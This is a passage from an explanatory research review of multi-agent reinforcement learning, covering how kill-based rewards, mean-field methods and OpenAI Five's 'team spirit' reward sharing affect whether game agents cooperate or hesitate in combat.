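The value of opening a fight depends on how often teammates take the kill, which changes as they learn. Teammates may be clumsy enough early in training to leave half the kills to the opener, but may leave almost none once they improve. The opener's stored experience still contains the earlier fights, so its estimates lag behind. If it then stops opening, the finishers run out of wounded enemies and their estimates become wrong too. Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*.

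Performance can also decline after training has succeeded. Lapan (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Hands-On*, used a DQN to train one Battle army against another that acted at random. The DQN found a decent policy within a two-hour run, but training diverged at the end. Changes in teammates' behavior are one of several possible causes.

Instead of learning separately, agents often share a single network that controls them all. The baseline algorithms in *MAgent* do this, adding a code for each agent's identity so that agents can behave differently. The openers' hits and the finishers' kills then update the same estimates, so the value of attacking an enemy with one hit left becomes an average over all the agents that attacked in that situation. If two agents strike together and each gets half the kills, that average is 2.4, and this value is passed back to the set-up hits. Openers can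 therefore learn from the finishers' reward, which is impossible with separate learners.

The disadvantage of a shared network is that agents with identical observations get identical action probabilities, so the network cannot assign one of them to open and the other to finish. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in two small games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action.

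| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

*Average reward in the experiments of Tessera and colleagues.*

Focus fire resembles the game that rewards identical actions, while dividing the work between an opener and a finisher resembles the game that rewards different actions. A shared network should therefore make it easier for agents to attack together and harder for them to take turns.

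Adding an identity code helps less than one might expect. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates, where learning from one agent's experience undoes what the network learned from another's. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that destructive conflict did not explain most of the loss in tasks whose successive phases call for different behaviour, although updates from different phases had less in common as the number of phases grew. A larger network did not help.

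The problem may be mild in Battle, where agents usually differ in position and health, so even a shared network can treat them differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that a shared network did about as well there as their method of sharing selected experiences, but much worse in Pursuit, a game in which several hunters have to tag a target from different sides.

### Hidden gifts

Agents can fail to learn to help each other even when helping requires no sacrifice and benefits the helper. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a game around such an act. Two agents move on a small grid, and each sees only the nine cells around it. Each has a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and if both doors are open within 150 turns, each agent receives another 1.0. The first agent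 to use the key should therefore drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its teammate left it there, so Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key a hidden gift.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, running each one ten times with 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random. With four of them, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether. With two others, the agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key afterwards. Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not solve the problem.

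Showing each agent its own previous action helped one of the four algorithms tested this way, a plain *policy-gradient* method, which makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. Its agents now opened both doors much more often than random agents, although their success varied widely. An agent needs to know that it dropped the key before it can connect the drop with a later reward, but the other three algorithms still failed with this information.

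The difficulty also depends on what the teammate is learning. Dropping the key brings the extra reward of 1.0 only if the other agent picks it up and opens its door, and that agent's policy keeps changing. Under one of the algorithms, the two agents' behaviour oscillated, and one dropped the key more often as the other dropped it less.

In the version published in 2026, Malenfant and Richards also changed the rewards for the policy-gradient agents. An extra reward for dropping the key after using it made them learn faster. A penalty for holding the key after opening the door made them avoid the key, although they needed it to earn anything. An attack penalty could similarly discourage agents from fighting at all, not just from making wasteful attacks. Malenfant and Richards also trained lone agents to fetch a key and open a door. A DQN never succeeded more than half the time, even after an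 extensive search for better settings, so passing a reward back through several steps can fail even without a teammate.

Dropping the key is like a set-up hit in that it helps only if a teammate finishes the task. But the agent that drops the key shares in the later reward, unlike an agent that wounds an enemy and loses the kill. The wounding agent's help is easier to see, though, because teammates can observe that an enemy is wounded, even if they can't observe who wounded it.

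### Passivity with other causes

Agents may also avoid fighting for reasons unrelated to who gets the kill. In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) present a battle simulator in which all members of a team receive the same reward, so no agent can lose a kill reward to a teammate. The reward is based on the difference between the two sides' average health, plus 1 for a win or minus 1 for a loss. They report that the penalty for losing often makes agents avoid combat. To discourage this, they count a game as a loss if time runs out with the two sides equally healthy.

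Approaching an enemy can also bring penalties before any reward. In two of the TABX scenarios, agents that enter the enemy's range keep receiving negative rewards until they land a hit, which requires precise positioning. In one of these scenarios, agents given a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states began to win a meaningful share of games only after 15 million steps.

Rewards for staying alive can have the same effect. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) trained two opponents that each earned a reward of 1 for every turn they survived. When death ended the game and brought a penalty of 1, the agents learned not to attack an opponent within reach. Neither had a teammate, so the way credit is divided among teammates cannot explain this behavior.

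Fanti then added a reward of 100 for a kill and a penalty of 100 for dying, but kills remained rare. A kill ends the game, so the killer stops receiving rewards for surviving. At Fanti's discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of survival rewards is worth 100, so the kill reward roughly cancels this loss. The risk of dying can then make avoiding a fight the better choice. The experiments were small, at 10 million steps, and the agents had trouble controlling their movements, which may also have contributed.

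Extra rewards meant to teach tactics can also encourage agents to avoid a fight. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), a training run collapsed after about 1.6 million steps because a squad and its opponent both retreated while the squad kept collecting these rewards. The researchers stopped assigning the retreat tactic against opponents that might also retreat. In simulated air combat, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a broader penalty for hitting friendly aircraft reduced these accidents but produced more draws, which suggests that the agents flew more cautiously.

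Training a single agent under the same rewards, against an enemy it could defeat alone, would help separate these causes from hesitation. If that agent also learns to stay away, competition for the kill cannot be the reason.

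## What happened when large teams were trained on this reward?

Ma and colleagues, who trained armies of 64 in Battle, give the most direct account of hesitation in trained agents. They wrote that agents hesitate to attack first because only the agent that lands the fatal attack gets the largest reward. Their rewards include no bonus for hitting an enemy, so each hit before the fatal one is a small loss. But they were trying to help an agent keep track of dozens of others, not to study hesitation, and they judged their method mainly by how often it won.

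### Replacing the neighbours with an average

An agent deciding whether to attack would benefit from knowing what its teammates are about to do. But 64 agents with 21 actions each can act in about 4 × 10⁸⁴ combinations, so no agent can learn a separate value for each combination. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced a shortcut called *mean-field Q-learning*, in which an agent treats all its neighbours as one average neighbour.

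Each neighbour's action becomes a list of 21 numbers, with a 1 for the action it chose and a 0 for each of the others. The agent then averages the lists of its N neighbours:

ā = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

The result, ā, gives the share of neighbours that chose each action. If one of four neighbours attacks to the north and the other three do nothing, ā contains 0.25 for attacking north and 0.75 for doing nothing. The agent learns a value Q(s, a, ā) for taking action a in state s when its neighbours behave like this on average. It updates the value after each turn:

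Q(s, a, ā) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a, ā) + α[r + γv(s′)]

This is the Q-learning update with ā added and the maximum over actions replaced by v(s′), the return the agent expects from the next state under its current policy.

The shortcut assumes that the value of everyone's actions together is the average of the values of pairs, each made up of the agent and one neighbour. The paper then approximates each pair's value by replacing the neighbour's action with the average action of all the neighbours. The largest errors cancel because the neighbours' deviations from their average add up to zero. The remaining errors are bounded if the value changes smoothly with the neighbours' actions.

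The average of the neighbours' actions can show that a quarter of them are attacking north, but not whether any of them is hitting the enemy in front of the agent. It also works poorly when neighbours do very different things. In the example above, the average distance between a neighbour's action and ā is 0.53. If the agent kept one average for attackers and another for idle neighbours, the distance would be zero. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated value is at most a constant times this distance, and they built a version of the method with a separate average for each type of agent.

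The average is also out of date, because teammates choose their actions simultaneously and the agent has to rely on what they did on the previous turn. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2021) tested agents that estimate the current average instead. Over 30 repetitions in Battle, they did better than mean-field agents that used the previous average. An agent deciding whether to open a fight needs such an estimate, since its choice depends on whether a teammate will attack on the same turn.

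### Giving some neighbours more weight

Ma and colleagues compared plain mean-field Q-learning with two versions that weight neighbours unequally. One uses *attention*, a neural-network technique, to score each neighbour from its attributes, including its observations. In the example they examined, attention gave high weights to nearby agents, whose observations resemble the agent's own.

The other version is their own method, causal mean-field Q-learning. It gives a neighbour more weight if that neighbour's action would change the agent's own policy. The agent calculates the weights in four steps:

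1. It works out its action probabilities using the plain average, ā.
2. It replaces ā with the action of one neighbour, a_k, and works out the probabilities again, as if all its neighbours were doing what neighbour k did.
3. It measures the distance d_k between the two sets of probabilities, and repeats this for every neighbour.
4. It turns the distances into weights.

The weight of neighbour k is

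w_k = (d_k + ε) / [(d₁ + ε) + (d₂ + ε) + … + (d_N + ε)]

The constant ε ≥ 0 evens out the weights. When it is very large, every neighbour gets nearly the same weight and the method becomes plain mean-field Q-learning. The agent uses the weighted sum of its neighbours' actions in place of ā.

Suppose replacing the attacking neighbour's action shifts the agent's policy by 0.30, while replacing the action of any one of three idle neighbours shifts it by 0.02. With ε = 0.01, the attacker's weight is 0.31/0.40, or about 0.78, compared with 0.25 in the plain average. With ε = 1, its weight is only 0.30.

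The word "causal" refers to the effect of a neighbour's action on the agent's own decision. The weights do not measure how much a neighbour contributed to a kill, so they don't solve the credit assignment problem for set-up hits. They also don't change the rewards, and in all three versions an agent still learns only from its own rewards. Knowing more about its teammates may help an agent join an attack at the right moment, but it may also help the agent wait for a teammate to attack first.

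Theory does not rule out waiting either. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that its method converges to a Nash equilibrium if every situation met in training has an equilibrium that is either the best outcome for every agent or one where no agent loses if the others depart from it. The three-hit game meets neither condition, because each agent wants the other to open and loses if the other stops opening. The paper reports that learning did not seem to need these conditions in practice. But agents could still wait after learning converges, because an equilibrium can involve waiting.

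### Which method won

Ma and colleagues trained each method by self-play, with the same method controlling both armies. The total reward stabilized for every method. The researchers then had the trained armies fight each other, 64 against 64.

| Method | How an agent takes account of its neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mean-field | Weights them by their effect on its policy | Best |
| Attention mean-field | Weights them by their attributes | Second |
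| Plain mean-field | Weights them equally | Third |
| Random weights | Weights them by random numbers | Worse than plain mean-field |
| Independent Q-learning | Ignores their actions | Worse than plain mean-field |

The random-weight control is the causal method with each measured effect replaced by a random one. It lost to the plain average, so the causal method's advantage does not come merely from treating neighbours unequally. The causal method also beat the other methods at every value of ε that Ma's team tried, from 0.001 to 1. At the higher values, its win rate came close to plain mean-field Q-learning's, as expected from the formula.

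Armies trained at 64 against 64 also fought with 100 or 400 agents against plain mean-field armies that had trained at that size. The causal army won close to 100% of its battles with 100 agents and 32% with 400. Of the armies trained at 64 against 64, the plain mean-field one adapted worst to the larger sizes, and the attention version did slightly better.

The 32% result is better than it looks, because the opponent had trained with 400 agents and the causal army had not. The near-perfect result with 100 agents is harder to interpret because the causal method already beat plain mean-field Q-learning with 64, so its wins reflect both its general strength and its ability to handle a larger army.

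An army can finish with more survivors either by fighting well or by waiting for the enemy to come to it, so none of these results measures hesitation.

### What the agents appeared to do

Ma and colleagues base their observations about behaviour on pictures of a causal army fighting a plain mean-field army, with 64 agents on each side. They describe agents in both armies as conservative when there are few of them. They also report that the causal army learned to besiege its opponents, while the plain mean-field army tended to confront them head-on.

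Besieging would be a sensible response to a final-blow reward, but it does not show that the agents were responding to that reward, because surrounding an enemy is also good tactics when a team shares all its rewards. Where two solid lines of agents meet, each agent is next to only three enemies, but a surrounded agent can have eight around it. Five attackers can kill a healthy enemy in a single turn, so when enough agents surround an enemy, none of them has to make a set-up hit on an earlier turn.

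When one causal agent attacked, adjacent teammates came to help. Ma's team interprets this as a way to earn the most reward for the least loss of health. The causal army also concentrated its attacks more on particular targets.

Kill stealing could also make agents gather around a target. After one hit, an enemy that started at full health needs four more, so a teammate that arrives next has a better chance at the final blow than it would have had by attacking first. Whether this discourages agents from attacking first depends on how the kills are divided. If the first attacker and four helpers each get a fifth of the kills, attacking first is still worthwhile, because at these rewards an agent can lose nearly nine kills in ten and still benefit from it.

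Ma's team describes the agents in the plain mean-field army as conservative when there are few of them, but also says that they keep attacking because they cannot tell which interactions matter. These descriptions could both be true if the army is cautious in small groups and aggressive in large ones, but there is no way to check without a count of attacks in each situation.

### Does the reward explain the caution?

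Ma and colleagues' explanation is plausible, because an agent loses reward for a set-up hit under their scheme. The Farama Foundation also considers coordination in Battle difficult because agents are rewarded for their own performance and not for their neighbours'. But this argument is based on the rules and doesn't depend on anyone having seen agents hesitate.

The evidence that the agents hesitated is weak. Ma's team judged this from pictures and did not measure how long agents waited or how often they passed up an attack. They also used the same rewards in every Battle run, so if the agents were cautious, the cause could have been the final-blow reward, the danger of fighting, or a failure to learn that early hits are useful.

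The caution in small groups fits two of these explanations equally well. Two agents need at least three turns to kill an enemy with full health, so they have to make set-up hits that five agents could avoid. But a small group also has fewer teammates to share the enemy's attacks, which would make caution sensible even if everyone got the reward for a kill.

Ma's team also saw passive agents in a predator-prey game, where slow predators earn 1 for surrounding faster prey. The predators' attacks do no damage, so none can lose a kill to a teammate. The researchers trained teams of 20 predators and tested them with 40, and more predators stood idle under the attention method than under the causal one. The rewards were the same under both methods, so the difference must come from what the agents learned. A similar failure could explain some of the caution in Battle.

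The earlier *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also trained armies of 64 by self-play, but its rewards included 0.2 for hitting an enemy. It reports that agents quickly learned to chase enemies and cooperate to kill them, and it does not mention hesitation. One would expect this if a hit bonus removes the reason to wait. However, the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate and neither counted opening attacks.

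The comparison shows that win rates are a poor measure of hesitation. Mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning both with and without the hit bonus, so its advantage cannot depend on overcoming hesitation that only the harsher rewards create. In the 2018 experiments, independent Q-learners did far better than agents trained with an *actor-critic* method, which learns a policy and a value estimate separately, even when the actor-critic agents knew their neighbours' average action.

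Other researchers have also kept the bonus. *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used the same rewards as the 2018 paper for a fair comparison. It says that it did not change them to encourage attacks, because each army's aim in training was to collect reward. Because the rewards stay the same, such comparisons don't test their effect.

### Newer experiments on Battle

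More recent studies use other measures. *SCoUT* trained armies of 20 to 100 agents against an opponent that had already learned to fight, and recorded how many enemies each army destroyed and how quickly. The table gives its results for battles of 64 agents against 64, with a limit of 200 turns. ExpoComm and CommFormer are other methods for teaching agents to communicate.

| Method | Battles won | Enemies destroyed | Average turns to destroy half the enemies |
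|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 100% | 98% | 24 |
| ExpoComm, changing partners | 95% | 94% | 59 |
| ExpoComm, fixed partners | 0% | 1% | Not reached |
| Independent Q-learning | 0% | 0% | Not reached |
| CommFormer | 0% | 0% | Not reached |

The independent Q-learners destroyed no enemies even though each hit brought a small net reward, so the penalty for attacking can't explain their failure. They may have stayed away from the enemy, died early, or spread their attacks over too many targets, but the results don't show which.

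Independent Q-learners also received a hit bonus in the 2018 experiments, and they learned to fight. One difference is that they started against opponents as unskilled as themselves, while the learners in *SCoUT* faced a trained army from the start. If the *SCoUT* learners died before they could learn to attack, the strong opponent could have made their army ineffective without any competition for kills.

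*SCoUT*'s fast kills are also weak evidence about the final-blow reward. *SCoUT* describes its task as having a reward that all agents share, and it trains them to maximize the team's total return. An agent trained this way has no reason to save the kill for itself. *SCoUT*'s success might come from this objective, from communication or from both.

*Mean-Field Diffuser* has the largest armies, with up to 10,000 agents. Its agents learn from recordings of armies trained with mean-field Q-learning, again with a reward of 0.2 for each attack. When 1,000 agents learned from recordings of fully trained armies, they improved on random play by 84.2% as much as the recorded armies had. A version of mean-field Q-learning trained on the same recordings improved by 72.3% as much.

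The paper also measures *exploitability*, which is how much an agent could gain by departing from the learned policy and would be zero in an exact equilibrium. *Mean-Field Diffuser* reports a value below 0.05 for Battle with 10,000 agents, on a scale where 1 is a theoretical maximum. For a kill reward of 5, a horizon of 100 turns and a discount factor of 0.99, that maximum is 5 × 100/0.01, or 50,000 units of reward, so 0.05 would represent 2,500 units. In the three-hit game, an agent gains only 0.1 units by leaving the set-up hit to its teammate, so this measure is much too coarse to detect that incentive.

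Research on other battle games avoids the issue by rewarding the whole team. In *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025), one team tries to reach target cells on a battlefield and the other tries to stop it. An agent is more likely to be knocked out if opponents outnumber its teammates in the same cell, which encourages agents to group together even though nobody earns anything for a kill. This is another reason not to treat massed attacks in Battle as evidence about the final-blow reward.

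### What a direct test would record

A simple measurement is the number of turns between when an agent first has an enemy within reach and when it first hits one. The armies in *SCoUT*'s battles start three cells apart, so they could make contact almost immediately. A long delay would show that agents were holding back, though not why.

The enemy's health would help explain the delay. An agent competing for final blows should attack an enemy with 2 health points or fewer and hold back from a healthy one, while an agent that has learned to avoid combat should hold back from both. The researcher would count the turns when an enemy was within reach and compare how often agents attacked at each level of health.

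The share of kills taken by agents that did not start the fight is also useful, but it needs a baseline. If five agents hit an enemy in turn, the last one gets the kill even though nobody waited on purpose. A high share suggests deliberate waiting only if it exceeds those agents' share of the damage, or if they stood within reach for several turns before striking.

Researchers could also place a trained agent beside a healthy enemy, first alone and then with a teammate who can also reach the enemy. If the agent attacks when alone but waits when the teammate is there, it is probably leaving the work to its teammate. If it waits because attacking is dangerous, it should attack more readily with a teammate, because the enemy then has two targets. An agent that never learned the value of early hits should wait in both cases.

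These measurements would show whether agents hesitate. To find out whether the final-blow reward causes the hesitation, researchers would have to train the same algorithm with different rewards, keeping everything else fixed. The most informative first step would be to compare Ma's rewards with the same rewards plus 0.2 for hitting an enemy, since that addition turns a set-up hit from a loss into a gain. Each version would need several training runs, because agents in one run might settle on a teammate who regularly attacks first, while those in another keep waiting for each other.

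Part of this work might need no new training. *Mean-Field Diffuser* used sets of 1,000 recorded battles, including some from half-trained armies and some from fully trained ones. If the recordings identify who hit whom, researchers could count the opening attacks and final blows and see whether agents become more reluctant to make opening attacks as training goes on. Those armies received the hit bonus, so the counts would be a baseline for armies trained without it.

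## How did OpenAI's Dota 2 agents come to fight as a team?

OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 learned to fight together while their developers gradually replaced individual rewards with shared ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, OpenAI Five, and includes its reward table. OpenAI Five is the best-documented large system trained in a game that itself rewards final blows.

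Dota 2 is played by two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a structure in the enemy's base. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game. It trained between June 2018 and April 2019 using PPO, playing 80% of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones. Copies of a single neural network controlled the five heroes, and an extra input identified which hero each copy was playing. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

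### A game that pays for the last hit

Heroes become stronger by collecting gold and experience. According to the Dota 2 Wiki, the gold for killing an enemy hero goes only to the hero that lands the killing blow. Others get a smaller assist payment and experience, or nothing, depending on how recently they damaged the target and how far away they are when it dies. Killing creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base, also brings gold and experience. According to Giant Bomb, opponents can "deny" a creep by killing it themselves.

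So a hit that helps a teammate kill an enemy hero often earns some reward in Dota 2, unlike in Ma and colleagues' version of Battle. But a hero that wounds an enemy and then has to retreat may get no reward for the hit.

OpenAI's agents first learned mainly from their own rewards. Gershgorn (2018) reported in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* that the agents learned to act selfishly and steal kills from each other. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, also described the early agents as selfish in an interview for Brightman's (2018) *Games Pushing AI to New Heights*, but did not mention kills. Neither article gives counts, so we don't know how common kill stealing was.

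The early agents seem to have fought readily. Berner and colleagues say the agents favoured large group battles over collecting resources. At one stage all five heroes stayed together on one of the map's three main paths and fought anyone who came.

The clearest case of agents avoiding a target involved Roshan, a powerful creature that belongs to neither team. Roshan easily beat the untrained agents, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they would have learned to stay away. OpenAI therefore started Roshan at a random level of health in each training game. When its health was low, even weak agents could kill it and discover that doing so was worthwhile. Low starting health reduces the danger and shortens the gap between the first hit and the reward, but it doesn't change which agent gets the reward.

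### Correcting the game's own payments

OpenAI rewarded each hero for the gold and experience it gained, so the training reward included what the game gives for a final blow. The table lists the reward terms that matter most for shared fights.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
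| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Landing a last hit | −0.16 | The hero that lands it |
| Falling from full health to none | −2 | That hero |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Destroying one of the outermost towers | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Winning | 5 | Every hero on the team |

The negative rewards for kills and last hits lower the total reward for these events without making it negative. Berner and colleagues explain that the reduction is there because the gold and experience gained are already worth a lot. A last hit is still worth about 0.4 with the reduction, compared with about 0.56 without it.

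The correction for a hero kill cancels the reward for 100 gold. Suppose the killer and an assisting teammate gain the same experience. The killer's reward is 0.3 higher than the teammate's if it gets 150 more gold, but 0.3 lower if it gets only 50 more. The correction therefore weakens the incentive to steal kills and can reverse it, though the killer keeps the extra gold, which will help it in later fights.

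In the three-hit game, a smaller kill reward makes agents less willing to attack first. Reducing it by the same proportion as OpenAI reduced the last-hit reward lowers each agent's chance of opening the attack from 0.52 to 0.43 (with c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95), because the first hit carries the same penalty but the kill it helps bring about is worth less.

Another of OpenAI's rules does reward the hero that opens the attack. Each hero's reward is reduced by the average reward of the enemy team, because one team's gain is the other's loss. When an enemy hero falls from full health to death, it loses 2 for its health and 1 for dying. This lowers the enemy average by 0.6, and every hero on the attacking team gains that amount. Some of the gain comes before the kill. Each attacking hero gains about 0.11 when the enemy loses the first half of its health, and about 0.29 when it loses the second half.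 This health-based gain disappears if the enemy heals.

A hit that sets up a kill therefore brings a reward even if a teammate lands the final blow. But all five heroes receive the reward, including any that stayed away, so a hero still does better if a teammate takes the risk, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

These values apply at the start of a game. For every ten minutes of play, OpenAI cut all rewards by 40%, except the reward for winning. Heroes become so powerful as a game goes on that late fights would otherwise have dominated what the agents learned.

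### Partial payment for damaging buildings

OpenAI split the reward for attacking most buildings into two parts. Two thirds came in proportion to the damage, and the rest came when the building fell. For an outermost tower, each hero received a total of 1.5 as the tower's health dropped to zero and another 0.75 when it was destroyed. The reward for damaging the ancient depended entirely on the ancient's health, and there was a separate reward for winning.

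An early attack on a tower earns a reward immediately, so the agents don't have to work out the value of the first hit from the tower's later destruction. Every teammate also gets the same 0.75 when the tower is destroyed, so no hero gains any of that reward by saving its attack for the final blow.

Heroes can still gain by leaving the danger to others. Suppose an attack removes 5% of a tower's health, but the attacker, starting from full health, loses 10% of its own. Each hero on the team receives a reward of 0.075 for the damage, but the attacker also loses about 0.1 for its injuries, which leaves it with about −0.025. The attack may be worthwhile because it also brings the tower closer to falling, but the attacker would earn more if a teammate did it.

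### Team spirit

OpenAI dealt with this remaining conflict by having teammates share their losses as well as their gains. *Team spirit*, written τ, is the fraction of each hero's reward that is replaced by the team average. If ρᵢ is the reward hero i would receive on its own and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the hero's final reward is

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

When team spirit (τ) is 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and when it is 1, all five receive the average. In the tower example, every hero, including the attacker, would then receive 0.055.

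Suppose one hero wounds an enemy, loses health worth 0.3 and retreats too far to receive anything for the kill. A second hero finishes the enemy and gains 300 gold and 200 experience, for a reward of 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.6. The other three heroes are elsewhere. The team's rewards add up to 1.3, an average of 0.26 per hero.

| Team spirit (τ) | Opener | Finisher | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
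| 0 | −0.30 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.13 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Subtracting the enemy's average reward, which these figures leave out, would add the same amount, up to 0.6, to every hero's reward at every level of team spirit.

The opener does worse than the three absent heroes until τ reaches 1. The difference is 0.3 × (1 − τ), and a hero gains this much by letting a teammate who would suffer the same loss open instead. At τ = 0.8 the gain is only 0.06. The finisher's advantage over the absent heroes shrinks in the same proportion, from 1.6 at τ = 0 to 0.32 at τ = 0.8, so stealing a kill also becomes less attractive.

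### Why the sharing started low

OpenAI wanted to reach τ = 1 so that each hero would act for the success of the whole team. But sharing rewards makes each hero's reward noisier. Berner and colleagues found that a lower team spirit reduced this noise early in training, when heroes were still learning the basics of fighting.

The noise grows quickly as τ rises. If the five heroes' own rewards vary independently and by the same amount, teammates account for about 2% of the variance in a hero's reward at τ = 0.3, 10% at 0.5, 44% at 0.8 and 80% at 1. A little sharing therefore adds hardly any noise, but it also leaves most of the conflict in place.

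In its first public account of the system, OpenAI (2018) said it raised team spirit from 0 to 1 during training. The later paper gives a range of 0.3 to 1 for the main run. OpenAI also tried choosing a random team spirit for each game and showing it to the agents, hoping they would explore both selfish and selfless play, but soon decided this didn't help.

Appendix O of the paper compares different values of team spirit early in training, using TrueSkill ratings to measure skill. On this scale, an agent that acts at random is rated 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning roughly 80% of games. The version of the agents that beat Team OG was rated 254.

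| Stage of training | Team spirit that reached it fastest |
|---|---|
| TrueSkill below 125 | 0 |
| TrueSkill 150 and 175 | 0.5 |

These results support starting with little sharing and increasing it, but they don't show that full sharing is best. Berner's team only hypothesized that full sharing, a value of 1, would do best later in training. The runs lasted about a week and used an eighth of the batch size of a later full-scale run. The team didn't repeat them for each value, although four runs with identical settings differed by only about 2 points. The runs measured only skill, so they don't show whether sharing reduced kill stealing.

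A later full-scale run, called Rerun, suggests that the agents did not need to share rewards fully. OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch for two months, keeping team spirit at 0.3 until the agent's rating reached 210, then raising team spirit to 0.8. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five with team spirit still at 0.8, before a planned increase to 1. It also trained in the final version of the environment from the beginning, which may explain much of its advantage.

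Rerun's agents became less skilled when they began using Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and can then be picked up by either team. The original agents had encountered the item only after team spirit reached 1. Berner's team suspects that the item made rewards more variable and therefore harder to predict, so the order in which agents encounter new items and new levels of reward sharing may matter.

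### Did team spirit produce the teamwork?

The trained agents appeared to cooperate. The professional commentator Blitz watched them in 2018 and compared them to "five selfless players". PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reported that they were good at starting fights and that, ten minutes into one match, they led by 13 kills to 4. OpenAI engineer Brooke Chan told Gershgorn that as team spirit rose, agents began to save one another and work together in fights.

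Chan's account fits the incentives, but the agents were also gaining experience during that time. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to train a team at τ = 0 for just as long and compare how it fought.

OpenAI also trained agents that were rewarded only for winning or losing. They received no reward for the final blow, and teammates received the same reward because they won or lost together. The agents reached a TrueSkill of 155, well above the roughly 100 of a hand-written program. They played the early game worse than agents trained with the detailed rewards, but learned to coordinate fights later in the game. So agents can learn to fight together without a reward for kills or a gradual increase in reward sharing.

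Agents rewarded only for the result needed much more experience to learn. The delay before the reward must be part of the reason, because OpenAI saw the same problem in one-against-one games, where no teammates affect the result. In those games, an agent rewarded only for the result learned about ten times more slowly and reached a rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent with detailed rewards.

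More training can make up for some of the disadvantage of rewarding only the result. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded this way reached superhuman play in a two-player strategy game, even though its self-play games last about 730 turns. In a smaller test, agents with extra rewards led agents without them by 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48 hours.

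### Kills and assists in Honor of Kings

*Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents Tencent's agent for one-against-one matches in Honor of Kings, a mobile game similar to Dota 2. The researchers started from OpenAI's rewards, and their version also has a negative entry for killing a hero. Since this agent has no teammates, the entry can't be there to prevent kill stealing.

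Tencent changed the rewards when it moved to teams of five. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same reward for an assist as for a kill, and so does *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

| Reward for | OpenAI Five | Honor of Kings, one against one (2019) | Honor of Kings, five against five (2020 and 2024) |
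|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a hero | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Assisting a kill | No separate reward | No separate reward | 1 |
| Attacking an enemy hero | No separate reward | No separate reward | 0.3 |
| Last hit | −0.16 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| One unit of gold | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

The systems use different scales, so rewards are best compared within each column. In the five-against-five version, a hero that wounds an enemy and leaves the kill to a teammate loses none of the main reward if the game credits it with an assist, though it may receive less gold. But a hero that barely took part also gets the full reward for an assist, so free-riding is still possible.

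Tencent's 20-hero version won all 30 of its test matches against professional teams. The 2020 paper's ablations cover the training method, value estimates, policy updates and choice of heroes, so they don't show how much the equal reward for assists contributed.

Gao, Liu and their co-authors faced another credit problem when they trained agents to help a human teammate. Adding the human's rewards to the agents' own could reward an agent for something the human had done without help. They therefore estimated how well the human would do alongside the original agents and rewarded the new agents only for improvements over that estimate.

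In a simpler task from *Mini Honor of Kings* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), five heroes fight a dragon and by default receive a reward in proportion to the health it loses, so the last hit earns no more than an earlier one that does the same damage. Common learning algorithms still did worse than a set of hand-written rules, so rewarding damage was not enough to make them play well.

*MOBA-VL* (2026) takes another approach, training an Honor of Kings agent on more than 2,000 minutes of human play from recorded demonstrations and livestreams. An agent that imitates people doesn't need a separate reward for kills, but it may copy their habit of competing for the last hit.

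## Which ways of dividing the reward remove the reason to wait?

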